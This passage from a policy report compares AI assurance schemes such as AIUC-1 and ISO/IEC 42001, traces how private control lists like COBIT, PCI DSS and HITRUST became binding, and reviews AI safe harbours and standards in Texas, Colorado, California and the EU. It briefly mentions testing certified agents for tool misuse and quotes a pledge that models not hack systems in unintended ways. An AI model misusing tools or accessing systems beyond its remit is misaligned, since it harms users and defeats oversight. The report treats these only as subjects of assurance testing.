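Zeltser notes that AIUC-1's controls map to two public lists of threats. The first, MITRE ATLAS, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The second, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, comes from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications.

A mapping to a threat is easier to check than a mapping to a law. For example, the OWASP list includes the misuse of tools, and the natural match in AIUC-1 is controls D003 and D004. An engineer can test that match by trying to make a certified agent misuse a tool. If the attack works, the controls don't deal with the threat as well as the table suggests. An engineer can't run a similar test on a mapping to the EU AI Act's duty to keep technical documentation.

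But an agent can resist every attack on both lists while its owner breaks the law, for example by ignoring requests under Colorado's new act to correct personal data. A vendor that advertises complete coverage of the OWASP list is therefore making a claim about security, not compliance.

Sensiba, one of AIUC-1's auditors, writes that the standard "operationalizes" frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and emerging legislation such as the EU AI Act. That could mean anything from matching their requirements exactly to covering the same topics. A mapping between AIUC-1 and the Act is hard to rely on unless it gives the version of each, because both keep changing.

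### What the AICPA has endorsed

The joint offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reported that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the offering is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

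Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 makes sense because each covers risks the other mostly misses. AIUC-1 adds tests for hallucinations and unauthorised actions, which a SOC 2 security report normally lacks. SOC 2 covers the ordinary security of the company that runs the agent, where a careless employee may be a bigger danger than a prompt written to manipulate the agent.

The two halves of a combined report could still cover different things, because management defines the system for SOC 2 and the vendor defines the agent for AIUC-1. The company that sells an AI receptionist to dental clinics might include its whole product in the SOC 2 half but only the appointment-booking agent in the AIUC-1 half, leaving out the agent that reads insurance details. A reader should also check who is responsible for each conclusion, since an accounting firm signs a SOC 2 opinion under the AICPA's professional standards,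 while AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates under its own.

The AICPA has endorsed AIUC as a partner and the combination as a product worth piloting. This helps AIUC compete with much older organisations for the trust of accountants and their clients. But the partnership does not make AIUC-1 part of the Trust Services Criteria, and it is not an approval of certificates that AIUC had already issued, such as Fieldguide's in May and KPMG's in August. A company doesn't need an AIUC-1 certificate to get a SOC 2 report. The draft criteria that the AICPA published later in October are a separate document, open to separate comments.

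The timing could give AIUC-1 more influence than its formal status suggests. If the joint offering launches on schedule, accountants will have it for most of 2027 before the AICPA's new points of focus on AI apply to all new engagements on 31 December. Auditors who want detailed AI tests before then will find them in AIUC-1, and may see little reason to switch afterwards.

### ISO/IEC 42001, STAR and HITRUST

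ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to govern AI. The organisation must set an AI policy, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, carry out internal audits, and have its leaders review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must record which apply to it and justify leaving any out.

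A certifier checks whether this system exists and works, but doesn't normally attack the company's models. The owner of the refund agent could satisfy the standard by identifying fraud as a risk, giving someone responsibility for it, choosing a treatment and reviewing the outcome every year. If the treatment worked badly, the certifier would look for signs that the company had noticed and was correcting it. This is worth certifying, because a company that never reviews its failures will keep repeating them. However, a customer can't infer from the certificate how often the agent pays a false claim.

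ISO/IEC 42001 has a clear advantage over AIUC-1 in who approves the auditors. Sensiba is approved under both schemes. Its ISO/IEC 42001 approval comes from ANAB, which didn't write the standard and doesn't insure the companies that pass. ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. Sensiba's AIUC-1 approval comes from AIUC, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation.

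Accreditation is worth checking even for ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier can sell a certificate without it. Schellman's head, Avani Desai, said in Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* that the firm "had to get accredited" before helping clients with the new standard.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, runs STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public registry where cloud and AI providers publish their security and privacy controls. The AI part draws on the Alliance's control catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. Some STAR entries are self-assessments, so a listing alone doesn't prove that an outsider has checked the provider's controls. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies could add an AIUC-1 trustmark.

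The trustmark makes certified vendors easier to find, but it appears on a whole company's listing even if only one of its agents is certified. The owner of the three agents described earlier could display it after certifying only the billing agent. The trustmark also provides less independent confirmation than it might seem to, because the Alliance is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1.

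| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR, for AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | AIUC, with a consortium | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Auditor | Firms such as Schellman and Sensiba; AIUC runs the technical tests | Certifiers such as BSI, Schellman and Sensiba | Nobody for a self-assessment; otherwise the auditor behind the listed certificate |
| Accreditor | AIUC | National bodies such as ANAB and the UK Accreditation Service | Depends on the listed certificate |
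| Object tested | An agent that the vendor chooses | The organisation's AI management system | The provider's controls |
| Retest interval | Technical tests every quarter, audit every year | Surveillance audit every year, full recertification every three years | Depends on the listed certificate |
| Published mappings | MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agent list, among others | NIST's site lists a crosswalk to its AI framework | From the AI Controls Matrix to several frameworks |

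HITRUST, a company whose security certification is common in American health care, also offers AI assessments. The audit firm I.S. Partners describes HITRUST's AI framework as a structured way to manage AI risk in regulated industries such as healthcare. Like AIUC, HITRUST writes the requirements, approves the assessor firms and issues the certificates. Its main attraction is probably convenience, because a hospital that already demands HITRUST certification from its suppliers can ask for the AI assessment too, without teaching its purchasing staff to read a new kind of report.

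### Who needs one of these certificates

In its press release, Fieldguide calls AIUC-1 "the world's reference standard" for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Announcements from certificate holders suggest a market at an earlier stage. Fieldguide was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to gain the certificate, and KPMG was the first Big Four firm. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to gain it. Since companies with such similar customers can each still be first in their category, most of their competitors are presumably selling without a certificate.

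AIUC-1 has influential supporters. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, lists JP Morgan, Salesforce, Oracle and Databricks among the other members. Schellman says the consortium includes more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. These companies buy a lot of software, and a few of them could make AIUC-1 compulsory for hundreds of suppliers by adding a line to their contracts. But security leaders can join the consortium to learn about agents or influence the standard without asking any supplier for a certificate.

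According to the podcast's summary, AIUC-1's 100-page audit report replaces about 70% of the back-and-forth over a vendor's security questionnaires. If that figure is roughly right, a vendor with many large customers has a good reason to pay for the audit. But Zeltser's advice to vendors suggests that AIUC-1 isn't a de facto standard yet. He writes that the clearest reason to pursue it "would be buyers asking for it", and otherwise recommends it mainly as a way to build trust early.

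SOC 2 is still the closest thing to a de facto standard for enterprise buyers of AI agents, though it was written for another purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established certificate made for AI, and KPMG and Fieldguide both hold it alongside AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is the strongest candidate to become the certificate buyers usually request for agents, because it is the only one of these schemes designed around testing the agent itself with attacks. The AICPA's launch in 2027 could speed this up considerably, because many software companies already pay an accountant for a SOC 2 report every year.

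None of these schemes does the same job for developers of frontier models, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. One such developer, Anthropic, announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and an auditor could find the management system in good order without testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

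AIUC-1 comes closer, because its Society domain covers cyberattacks and national security, but its tests examine an agent as a business has set it up. AIUC told the FSB that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a deployed agent has proper controls. Tests of a deployed agent, such as KPMG's interviewing tool, likewise reveal very little about what the underlying model could do without the business's restrictions, or about how the model's developer uses more powerful models that it hasn't released.

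## How earlier control lists became binding in security and finance

No law requires a software company to hold a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate. Several older lists of controls also began as voluntary documents from private bodies, but auditors, card networks and health insurers each made one of them nearly mandatory. A list for banks may now be moving in the same direction, with help from the US Treasury.

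### Sarbanes-Oxley and the COBIT list

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, a public company's management must assess every year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and the company's auditor must attest to that assessment (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, a 2025 review by GAO, Congress's audit office). Internal control means the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a second signature on large payments. Section 404 doesn't list the checks a company needs.

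The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told companies to use a recognised framework and mentioned COSO, but COSO had too little detail on computers for most of them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to regulate auditors, named four areas of computer control in its Auditing Standard No. 2 of March 2004: developing programs, changing them, running them, and limiting access to programs and data. The standard did not specify which controls a company needed in each area, so companies had to look for that detail elsewhere.

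Many looked to the IT Governance Institute, a sister organisation of the professional association for IT auditors. The institute already published COBIT, a general catalogue for managing computer systems, with 34 processes and 318 detailed objectives by the Journal of Accountancy's count. The institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004) cut COBIT down to 12 objectives and mapped them to the PCAOB's four areas and to COSO. It also included sample controls and tests, because readers of an earlier draft had asked for them.

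Deloitte, Ernst & Young and KPMG contributed to the list, and PricewaterhouseCoopers had people on the institute's boards. These four firms audited most large American companies, so a finance director could reasonably guess that the auditor would recognise the list. But the document said that it "should not be a basis for audit reliance", that each company should adapt it, and that neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had endorsed it.

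Although no authority had made COBIT compulsory, public companies had "widely adopted" it for their computer controls by 2006, according to Cutter Consortium's *Mapping CobiT, COSO, and PCAOB*. The Journal of Accountancy gave COBIT's existing mapping to COSO as one reason. A company couldn't file its annual report properly without the auditor's attestation, and few finance directors would have wanted to argue with the auditor about an unfamiliar list of controls.

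The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) cites a survey of 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion. In the first year, they spent an average of $4.36 million and nearly 27,000 hours on section 404, equivalent to about 13 people working full time for a year. The board concluded that costs had been "too high" and criticised auditors who had used one-size-fits-all plans based on standardised checklists. It didn't blame COBIT by name, and computer controls were only part of the work, so COBIT can't account for the whole cost. But a list with ready-made tests makes auditing by checklist much easier.

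The checklists also made some audits worse. PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) found that most of the selected audits its inspectors reviewed started with detailed tests of individual processes rather than with the accounts most likely to be wrong. Auditors often tested everything to the same depth, so they did more than they needed to in safe areas and too little in some riskier ones. Some auditors didn't adequately test the controls over financial disclosures, where the risk of fraud or error is relatively high.

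### What Auditing Standard No. 5 changed

The PCAOB replaced the standard with *Auditing Standard No. 5* in June 2007. Under the new standard, an auditor starts from the financial statements, works out what could make a figure materially wrong, and then picks the controls that would prevent or catch the error.

Suppose a retailer records most of its revenue through one billing system. "Define and manage service levels" is one of the 12 COBIT-based objectives, so an auditor working down the list might test whether the IT department answers its help desk as quickly as it promised. An auditor following the new standard would start with the revenue figure and soon ask who can change prices in the billing system. That auditor would probably never look at the help desk, because the standard doesn't require tests of controls whose failure couldn't reasonably lead to a material error. The auditor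 also doesn't have to test both controls when two guard against the same mistake, unless the duplication is itself the purpose.

A note in the standard adds that identifying computer risks and controls "is not a separate evaluation". That removed the main reason for auditors to check every item on a separate list of computer controls. Companies could keep using COBIT to organise their own work, but auditors could ignore most of it.

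The PCAOB's old standard required walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a transaction through the company's systems from start to finish. In the release accompanying the new standard, the PCAOB admitted that some auditors may have performed walkthroughs to meet the requirement without achieving their purpose. It replaced the requirement with a list of things the auditor must understand and let auditors choose the method. The board also dropped some detailed steps from its draft because they could encourage a "checklist approach".

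Section 404 probably improved financial controls overall, but the evidence is limited. The PCAOB reported higher-quality financial reporting, and 79% of 222 financial executives in a 2004 survey said their companies' controls had become stronger, though having just spent heavily on those controls may have biased their answers. GAO examined 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of those exempt from the auditor's attestation, 73% reported ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, which also included only companies that had needed to correct their accounts. None of this evidence separates the effect of the COBIT list from the effect of the law.

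Since then, the government has mostly reduced the number of companies that need the attestation. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies.

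### The card networks' standard in three state laws

A shop that takes cards has a general duty to protect its customers' card data. The card networks turned this duty into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a detailed set of security rules that a council founded by the networks now maintains. The networks enforce it by contract through the banks that process card payments. A shop that refuses to comply risks penalties or, eventually, losing the ability to take cards, so PCI DSS was binding on most retailers before any legislature mentioned it.

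Three states then used the standard in different ways. Minnesota acted first, in 2007, and took only one idea from it. Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* bars businesses from keeping a card's security code, PIN data or full magnetic stripe contents after the bank has authorised the payment, or for more than 48 hours after authorisation if the customer used a debit card with a PIN. A business that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must pay the banks' costs of cancelling and reissuing cards. Banks can also recover what they spend on notifying and compensating customers, minus anything a card company has already repaid, according to the text in FindLaw's *Access devices; breach of security* (2025).

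PCI DSS contains the same ban as the Minnesota law, which is why Credit Union Times' *Minnesota Becomes First State to Require PCI Data* (2007) linked the two. The headline overstates what the law requires, because a Minnesota shop could ignore nearly everything else in PCI DSS without breaking it.

Nevada adopted the whole of PCI DSS in 2009. Businesses that accept cards "shall comply with the current version", according to the statute as printed in Justia's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013). The word "current" lets the council change the legal duties of Nevada's retailers without a vote by the state's legislators, as happened when version 4.0 replaced version 3.2.1 in 2024. A business that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless its own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009),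 a blog post by the law firm InfoLawGroup, said the statute gave PCI DSS "the force of law" and provided a partial safe harbour. The section is still listed in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 603A* (2026).

A bill from the Washington State Legislature (2007) would have similarly required businesses that store card data to comply with PCI DSS, but the law the state enacted in 2010 doesn't. InfoLawGroup's *FAQ on Washington State's PCI Law* (2010) calls it a "sword and shield law" because it gives banks a way to recover the cost of reissuing cards and gives businesses a way to avoid paying. A business owes the money if its failure to take reasonable care caused the breach, unless the data were encrypted or it had passed a PCI assessment within the previous year. The law covers only businesses that handle at least six million card transactions a year, plus payment processors and vendors, as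 Mondaq's *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact a Law Connected to PCI DSS* explains.

| | Minnesota | Nevada | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a business comply with PCI DSS? | No, but it must obey one similar ban on storing data | Yes, with the current version | No |
| When does it pay after a breach? | If it kept the forbidden data | The statute protects it from damages if it complied, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct | If it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the breach |
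| What is a recent PCI assessment worth? | The statute gives it no role | It helps to show compliance | It removes liability for the cost of reissuing cards |

A law built around a certificate can protect a business for passing an assessment, as Washington's does, or for following the standard, as Nevada's does. Suppose a large retailer passes its assessment in March, an engineer disables an important firewall rule in June, and thieves get in through the gap in July. In Nevada, the retailer would have trouble showing that it was complying at the time of the breach. In Washington, it would still be protected, because the Washington State Legislature's *Certification of Enrollment* (2009) makes the assessment "nonrevocable" for this purpose. The legislators presumably worried that investigators can nearly always find some violation after a breach, which would have made the protection worthless.

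Minnesota's ban is the clearest practical improvement in any of these cases, since thieves can't steal a security code that a shop has already deleted. The benefit of the other two laws is much harder to measure because retailers' contracts already required them to follow PCI DSS. Washington's shield also depends on the quality of the assessment behind it, and researchers have found that some approved PCI scanners miss serious flaws.

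### HITRUST and the health insurers

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to protect electronic health records with reasonable and appropriate measures. HITRUST said it existed because of this flexibility. In a letter to NIST, *Views on the Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, it complained that the rule's "lack of prescriptiveness" had led organisations to interpret it differently and to report on their security in incompatible ways.

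HITRUST responded with a catalogue of more specific requirements, scaled to each organisation. In HITRUST's 2013 example, an organisation with 101 to 1,000 employees may need one dedicated officer for security, privacy and compliance. One with more than 1,000 may need several officers, contacts in every business unit and a formal steering committee. An auditor can check these requirements in minutes, but can't check "reasonable and appropriate" that quickly. Employee count is a crude measure of risk, though. A company with 90 employees that processes insurance claims for ten million patients has more to lose than a chain of nursing homes with 1,100 employees. HITRUST also considers other risk factors, and employee count was just the measure for this control.

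Large insurers made the catalogue compulsory for their suppliers. Many health companies already accepted HITRUST assessment reports when CVS Caremark, Humana, UnitedHealth and several others announced that they would start to require them. Dark Reading's *Healthcare Industry Leaders Collaborate To Streamline Third Party Assessment Process* attributes the requirement to the cost of redundant assessments. A billing company with 30 insurers as customers might otherwise answer 30 questionnaires about the same servers.

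In 2015 five insurers (Anthem, Health Care Services Corp., Highmark, Humana and UnitedHealth) went further and demanded certification. Health IT Answers' *HITRUST CSF Assurance Program Adoption* reported that another 7,500 organisations would need a certificate within 24 months. At about 72 organisations a week, assessors could hardly avoid standardising their work. SC Magazine's *Health orgs asking third party associates to get CSF certification* gives a second motive for the demand, alarm at how many breaches had come through suppliers.

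The insurers belonged to HITRUST, so they were imposing their own industry group's scheme. They also had good reason to want it to work, since they would suffer when a supplier lost their members' records. Highmark, one of the insurers, did not yet have the certificate it was asking suppliers to get, but expected to receive it in a few months, according to Health Data Management's *Payers, Vendors Impose Security Certification on Business Associates*. Its representative said Highmark could have finished earlier by choosing a narrow scope, a shortcut that a supplier in a hurry would also have noticed.

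The federal health department, which enforces HIPAA, has not accepted a private certificate as a substitute for obeying the rule. In January 2025 it proposed adding more of the missing detail to the rule, including encryption and multi-factor authentication for nearly everyone. If the government adopts that proposal, HITRUST will have less detail to supply. Meanwhile, buyers have kept asking for private reports. PEEHIP (2026), the supplier policy of the health plan for Alabama's public-school employees, covers both SOC 2 Type II reports and HITRUST certification.

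HITRUST certification must have saved suppliers from answering some duplicate questionnaires, but it is hard to tell whether it has made patients' records safer. Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified suppliers would be misleading on its own, because careful companies are more likely to get certified.

### The banks' profile and its extension to AI

American banks, by contrast, had plenty of detailed cybersecurity requirements, but these came from several federal agencies, state regulators and foreign supervisors, each with its own wording. So financial companies and their trade associations wrote a version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework adapted to their industry, known as a profile. The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of such companies and associations, now maintains the profile.

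The CRI Profile condenses more than 2,000 regulatory provisions into roughly 300 statements. A bank can assess itself against each statement once and use the answer with several supervisors. Each statement covers about seven provisions on average, so, as in any central catalogue, a detail that only one regulator requires can be left out.

Bank supervisors had their own tool, the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. Their coordinating body, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), had released it for voluntary use in June 2015. The OCC told its banks that the FFIEC would retire the tool on 31 August 2025 rather than update it, because newer government and industry resources were available. The OCC still considered the tool's basic controls sound.

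In carefully worded advice, the FFIEC said banks "may also consider" industry resources such as the CRI Profile and the Center for Internet Security's controls. It left each bank responsible for making sure its tool supported an effective control environment. Anders' *Consider These FFIEC CAT Alternatives as August Sunset Nears*, a guide from an accounting firm, compared four possible replacements, so banks had a choice.

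Still, the supervisors had withdrawn the official tool and named a private one as a possible replacement. They also held a webinar on version 2.1 of the Profile on 13 August, less than three weeks before the retirement date, according to FFIEC's *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition* (2025). A compliance officer at a small bank would probably conclude that an examiner is unlikely to object to the Profile, which is a strong reason to choose it, though much weaker than a legal duty.

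In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the CRI had developed with more than 100 financial institutions and the industry's coordinating council, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts NIST's AI framework for banks and other financial companies and contains 230 control objectives, about three for each of NIST's 72 subcategories. The CRI expanded one very general text here, which is the reverse of what it does in the Profile.

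A company using the Cyber Risk Institute's FS AI RMF first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework sorts its objectives by stage of adoption, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A credit union with one chatbot therefore doesn't face the same list as a bank that builds its own lending models. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes a matrix that links each objective to a statement of the risk and to principles of trustworthy AI. KPMG staff contributed to the framework, and the firm now publishes a guide to it, so it is well placed to sell related advice.

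The framework is voluntary. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls it "soft law" and predicts that it will become an important reference in examinations, internal audits, supplier oversight and contract negotiations even if no regulator formally adopts it. Lowenstein Sandler goes further and describes many of the controls as tied to evidence that companies expect to withstand audit and supervisory review. Both are law firms that advise companies on such matters, so they benefit commercially if companies worry about the framework. Their prediction is still plausible, because the OCC's own 2026 guide for examiners labels its controls "illustrative", and an examiner who wants something more definite could easily turn to a list of 230 objectives that carries the Treasury's name.

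It is too early to know whether the AI framework has improved anything. The older Profile probably reduces duplicated paperwork, which frees security staff for other work but doesn't prove that banks have become harder to attack.

### A list that companies could ignore

These cases suggest that four conditions help a private list become binding: a duty that lacks detail, a powerful party that insists on the list, an audit that many firms can repeat cheaply, and no official alternative. These lists all succeeded, so a better test of the conditions is a list that had most of the same advantages and failed.

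In the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, an article in the Journal of Accountancy argued that companies should use the AICPA's Trust Services criteria, now the basis of SOC 2, instead of COBIT to assess their computer controls under section 404. The duty to assess controls was equally vague for both, no official list competed with either, and Trust Services came from the accountants' own professional body. Yet when Cutter Consortium described the frameworks that public companies had widely adopted, it named only COBIT and COSO. Some companies may have used Trust Services for section 404, but the criteria don't seem to have become a requirement.

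The best explanation is that nobody with power over the companies insisted on Trust Services. COBIT already had a published mapping to COSO and the PCAOB's four areas, and the largest audit firms had contributed to it. A company that preferred Trust Services would have had to persuade its auditor that the unfamiliar list was good enough. Years later, the criteria became very hard for software companies to avoid because their business customers began asking for SOC 2 reports. The criteria had changed somewhat by then, but the new demand from customers was a much bigger difference.

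| List | Did the duty lack detail? | Who insisted? | Was the audit repeatable? | Was there an official alternative? | How binding did it become? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBIT list, section 404 | Yes | Auditors, in practice | Yes, but the whole process was expensive | No | Hard to avoid until the 2007 standard |
| PCI DSS | Yes | Card networks | Yes | No | By contract, then by statute in Nevada |
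| HITRUST | Yes | Large insurers | Yes | No official certificate | By contract, for many suppliers |
| CRI Profile | No, banks had too many detailed rules | Nobody yet | Yes, by self-assessment | Yes, until August 2025, and NIST's framework remains | Optional |
| Trust Services, section 404 | Yes | Nobody | Yes | No | Optional |

A cheap audit seems to be the least important condition. Section 404 cost large companies millions of dollars each, and they paid because the law required it. Cost matters more when a supplier can drop a demanding customer, or when an insurer wants certificates from thousands of small companies that couldn't afford a long examination.

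A private list can stay in use even when there is an official alternative. The CRI Profile existed for years alongside the supervisors' own tool, and a private list that is kept current can outlast a public one that isn't. For the AI framework, the missing condition is a party that requires its use. A few large banks could do this without any action by a regulator, by writing the 230 objectives into their contracts with AI vendors.

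Section 404 is also the only of these cases where a public body clearly reversed the damage a checklist had done. The PCAOB could do this because its inspectors had the right to read auditors' files, and they found the problem in the first year's audits. No public inspector routinely reads the files behind a HITRUST certificate or a PCI assessment, so a similar problem there could go unnoticed outside the industry for much longer.

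## What gives a private mapping legal or commercial force over AI

Auditors, card networks and health insurers made the earlier control lists binding by requiring them. So far, hardly anyone with that kind of power has required an AI certificate. Some laws give credit for following a recognised framework, but a vendor's crosswalk, or a certificate built on one, helps earn that credit only if it provides what the law's wording requires.

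### Texas and the NIST defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a safe harbour for AI. A safe harbour is a legal provision that fully or partly protects an organisation if it follows a named or recognised framework. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the act applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, and to businesses whose products Texans use. It bans a short list of uses, such as building AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the attorney general enforces it, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025).

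The safe harbour is narrower than vendors' marketing might suggest. It protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including an internal review. A review counts only if the company also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The profile, a 2024 companion to NIST's main framework, lists suggested actions against 12 risks, including fabricated answers and help with making weapons. Even a company that follows the profile in full is not protected by this provision if a newspaper finds the violation first.

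Suppose a letting agency's internal review finds that a manager deliberately tuned the tenant-screening software to reject applicants of one religion. The agency would have to show that its own review found the problem and that it had been managing risk in line with the profile. A crosswalk could help the agency organise its evidence, but it wouldn't prove either point. Many crosswalks don't cover the profile, because they map the 72 subcategories of the main framework instead.

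An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be more useful to the agency because the standard is international and an outsider has checked that the holder follows it. AIUC-1 would be harder to rely on, because the agency would first have to persuade the attorney general or a court that a private standard for AI agents counts as a recognised framework for managing risk.

Bias certificates are worth less in Texas than in New York. A violation of the Texas act requires intent, which unequal outcomes alone don't prove, so the score ratios that Warden measures would address only part of a Texas case. The act also overrides local rules on the use of AI (Texas Legislature, 2025), so a Texas city can't require annual bias audits as New York City does.

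### Colorado's abandoned safe harbour

Colorado also planned a safe harbour, then dropped it. Its 2024 act would have given companies a defence if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and had found and fixed the violation themselves. The state replaced the act after two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). The governor signed the replacement about six weeks before the old act's start date of 30 June 2026, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A company that bought a certificate mainly to qualify for the defence wasted some money.

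GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to the new law, still recommends both frameworks as good practice but says that following them is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado". This statement is more believable because a vendor has little reason to play down the legal value of frameworks.

The new act, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers technology that helps make consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the threshold is whether the tool "materially influence[s]" the decision. A certificate can't satisfy the act's duties on notices, corrections and human review. The attorney general's clarifying rules are still to come, according to GLACIS, and they could give frameworks some role.

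The act also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). An employer that discriminates while using a hiring tool therefore can't make the vendor pay for the employer's share of the liability, even if the tool is certified and the contract includes such a clause.

### Standards that a developer names for itself

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, and how they use outside evaluators. The law doesn't name a standard or require a certificate.

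A developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. If a developer promised an annual ISO/IEC 42001 audit and then skipped one, the state could take it to court, even though no law had required the audit. This is the most direct way a private standard can bind a frontier developer in the United States. It also gives developers good reason to promise very little, since a promise to "take account of relevant standards" is almost impossible to break.

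In a June blueprint, OpenAI proposed writing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then overriding state laws (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). If Congress passed the proposal, the same arrangement would apply nationwide.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU AI Act gives a standard much more legal weight than these American laws do, provided the standard has gone through an official procedure. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard on a particular duty, assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An AI system that meets the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't.

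The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026 and have divided the other duties for high-risk systems among several companion standards.

| Standard, by draft number | Subject | Part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
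| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |

A hiring-software company that met only EN 18286 would have no presumption of conformity for its training data or its accuracy. A published standard creates a presumption only if the Commission separately decides to cite it, and the Commission can refuse or attach restrictions. A vendor that advertises EN 18286 as proof of legal compliance should be able to give the date and number of the decision that cites it.

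The standards missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and their absence was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in the same 2026 regulation that weakened Article 4. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

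An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the presumption, for three reasons. First, the Commission has not cited the standard for this purpose, and a standard gives no presumption without a citation, however good its content. Second, ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as something that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO standard, a bank could reasonably decide that wrongly refusing a few hundred loans was a small risk to the bank. Third, Article 17 requires things specific to EU law, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

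A crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 can still save a company work by showing which procedures the company already has. But it can't transfer the presumption of conformity from one standard to the other, even if every row is marked "Equal".

For most high-risk systems, including hiring software, the company assesses its own system whether or not it uses harmonised standards, so the presumption of conformity they give mainly helps in a dispute with an authority. Harmonised standards matter more for biometric systems, which a company may assess on its own only if it applies the standards in full. Otherwise it must pay a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government, to do it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't exempt the company from that assessment.

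### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
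2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside.
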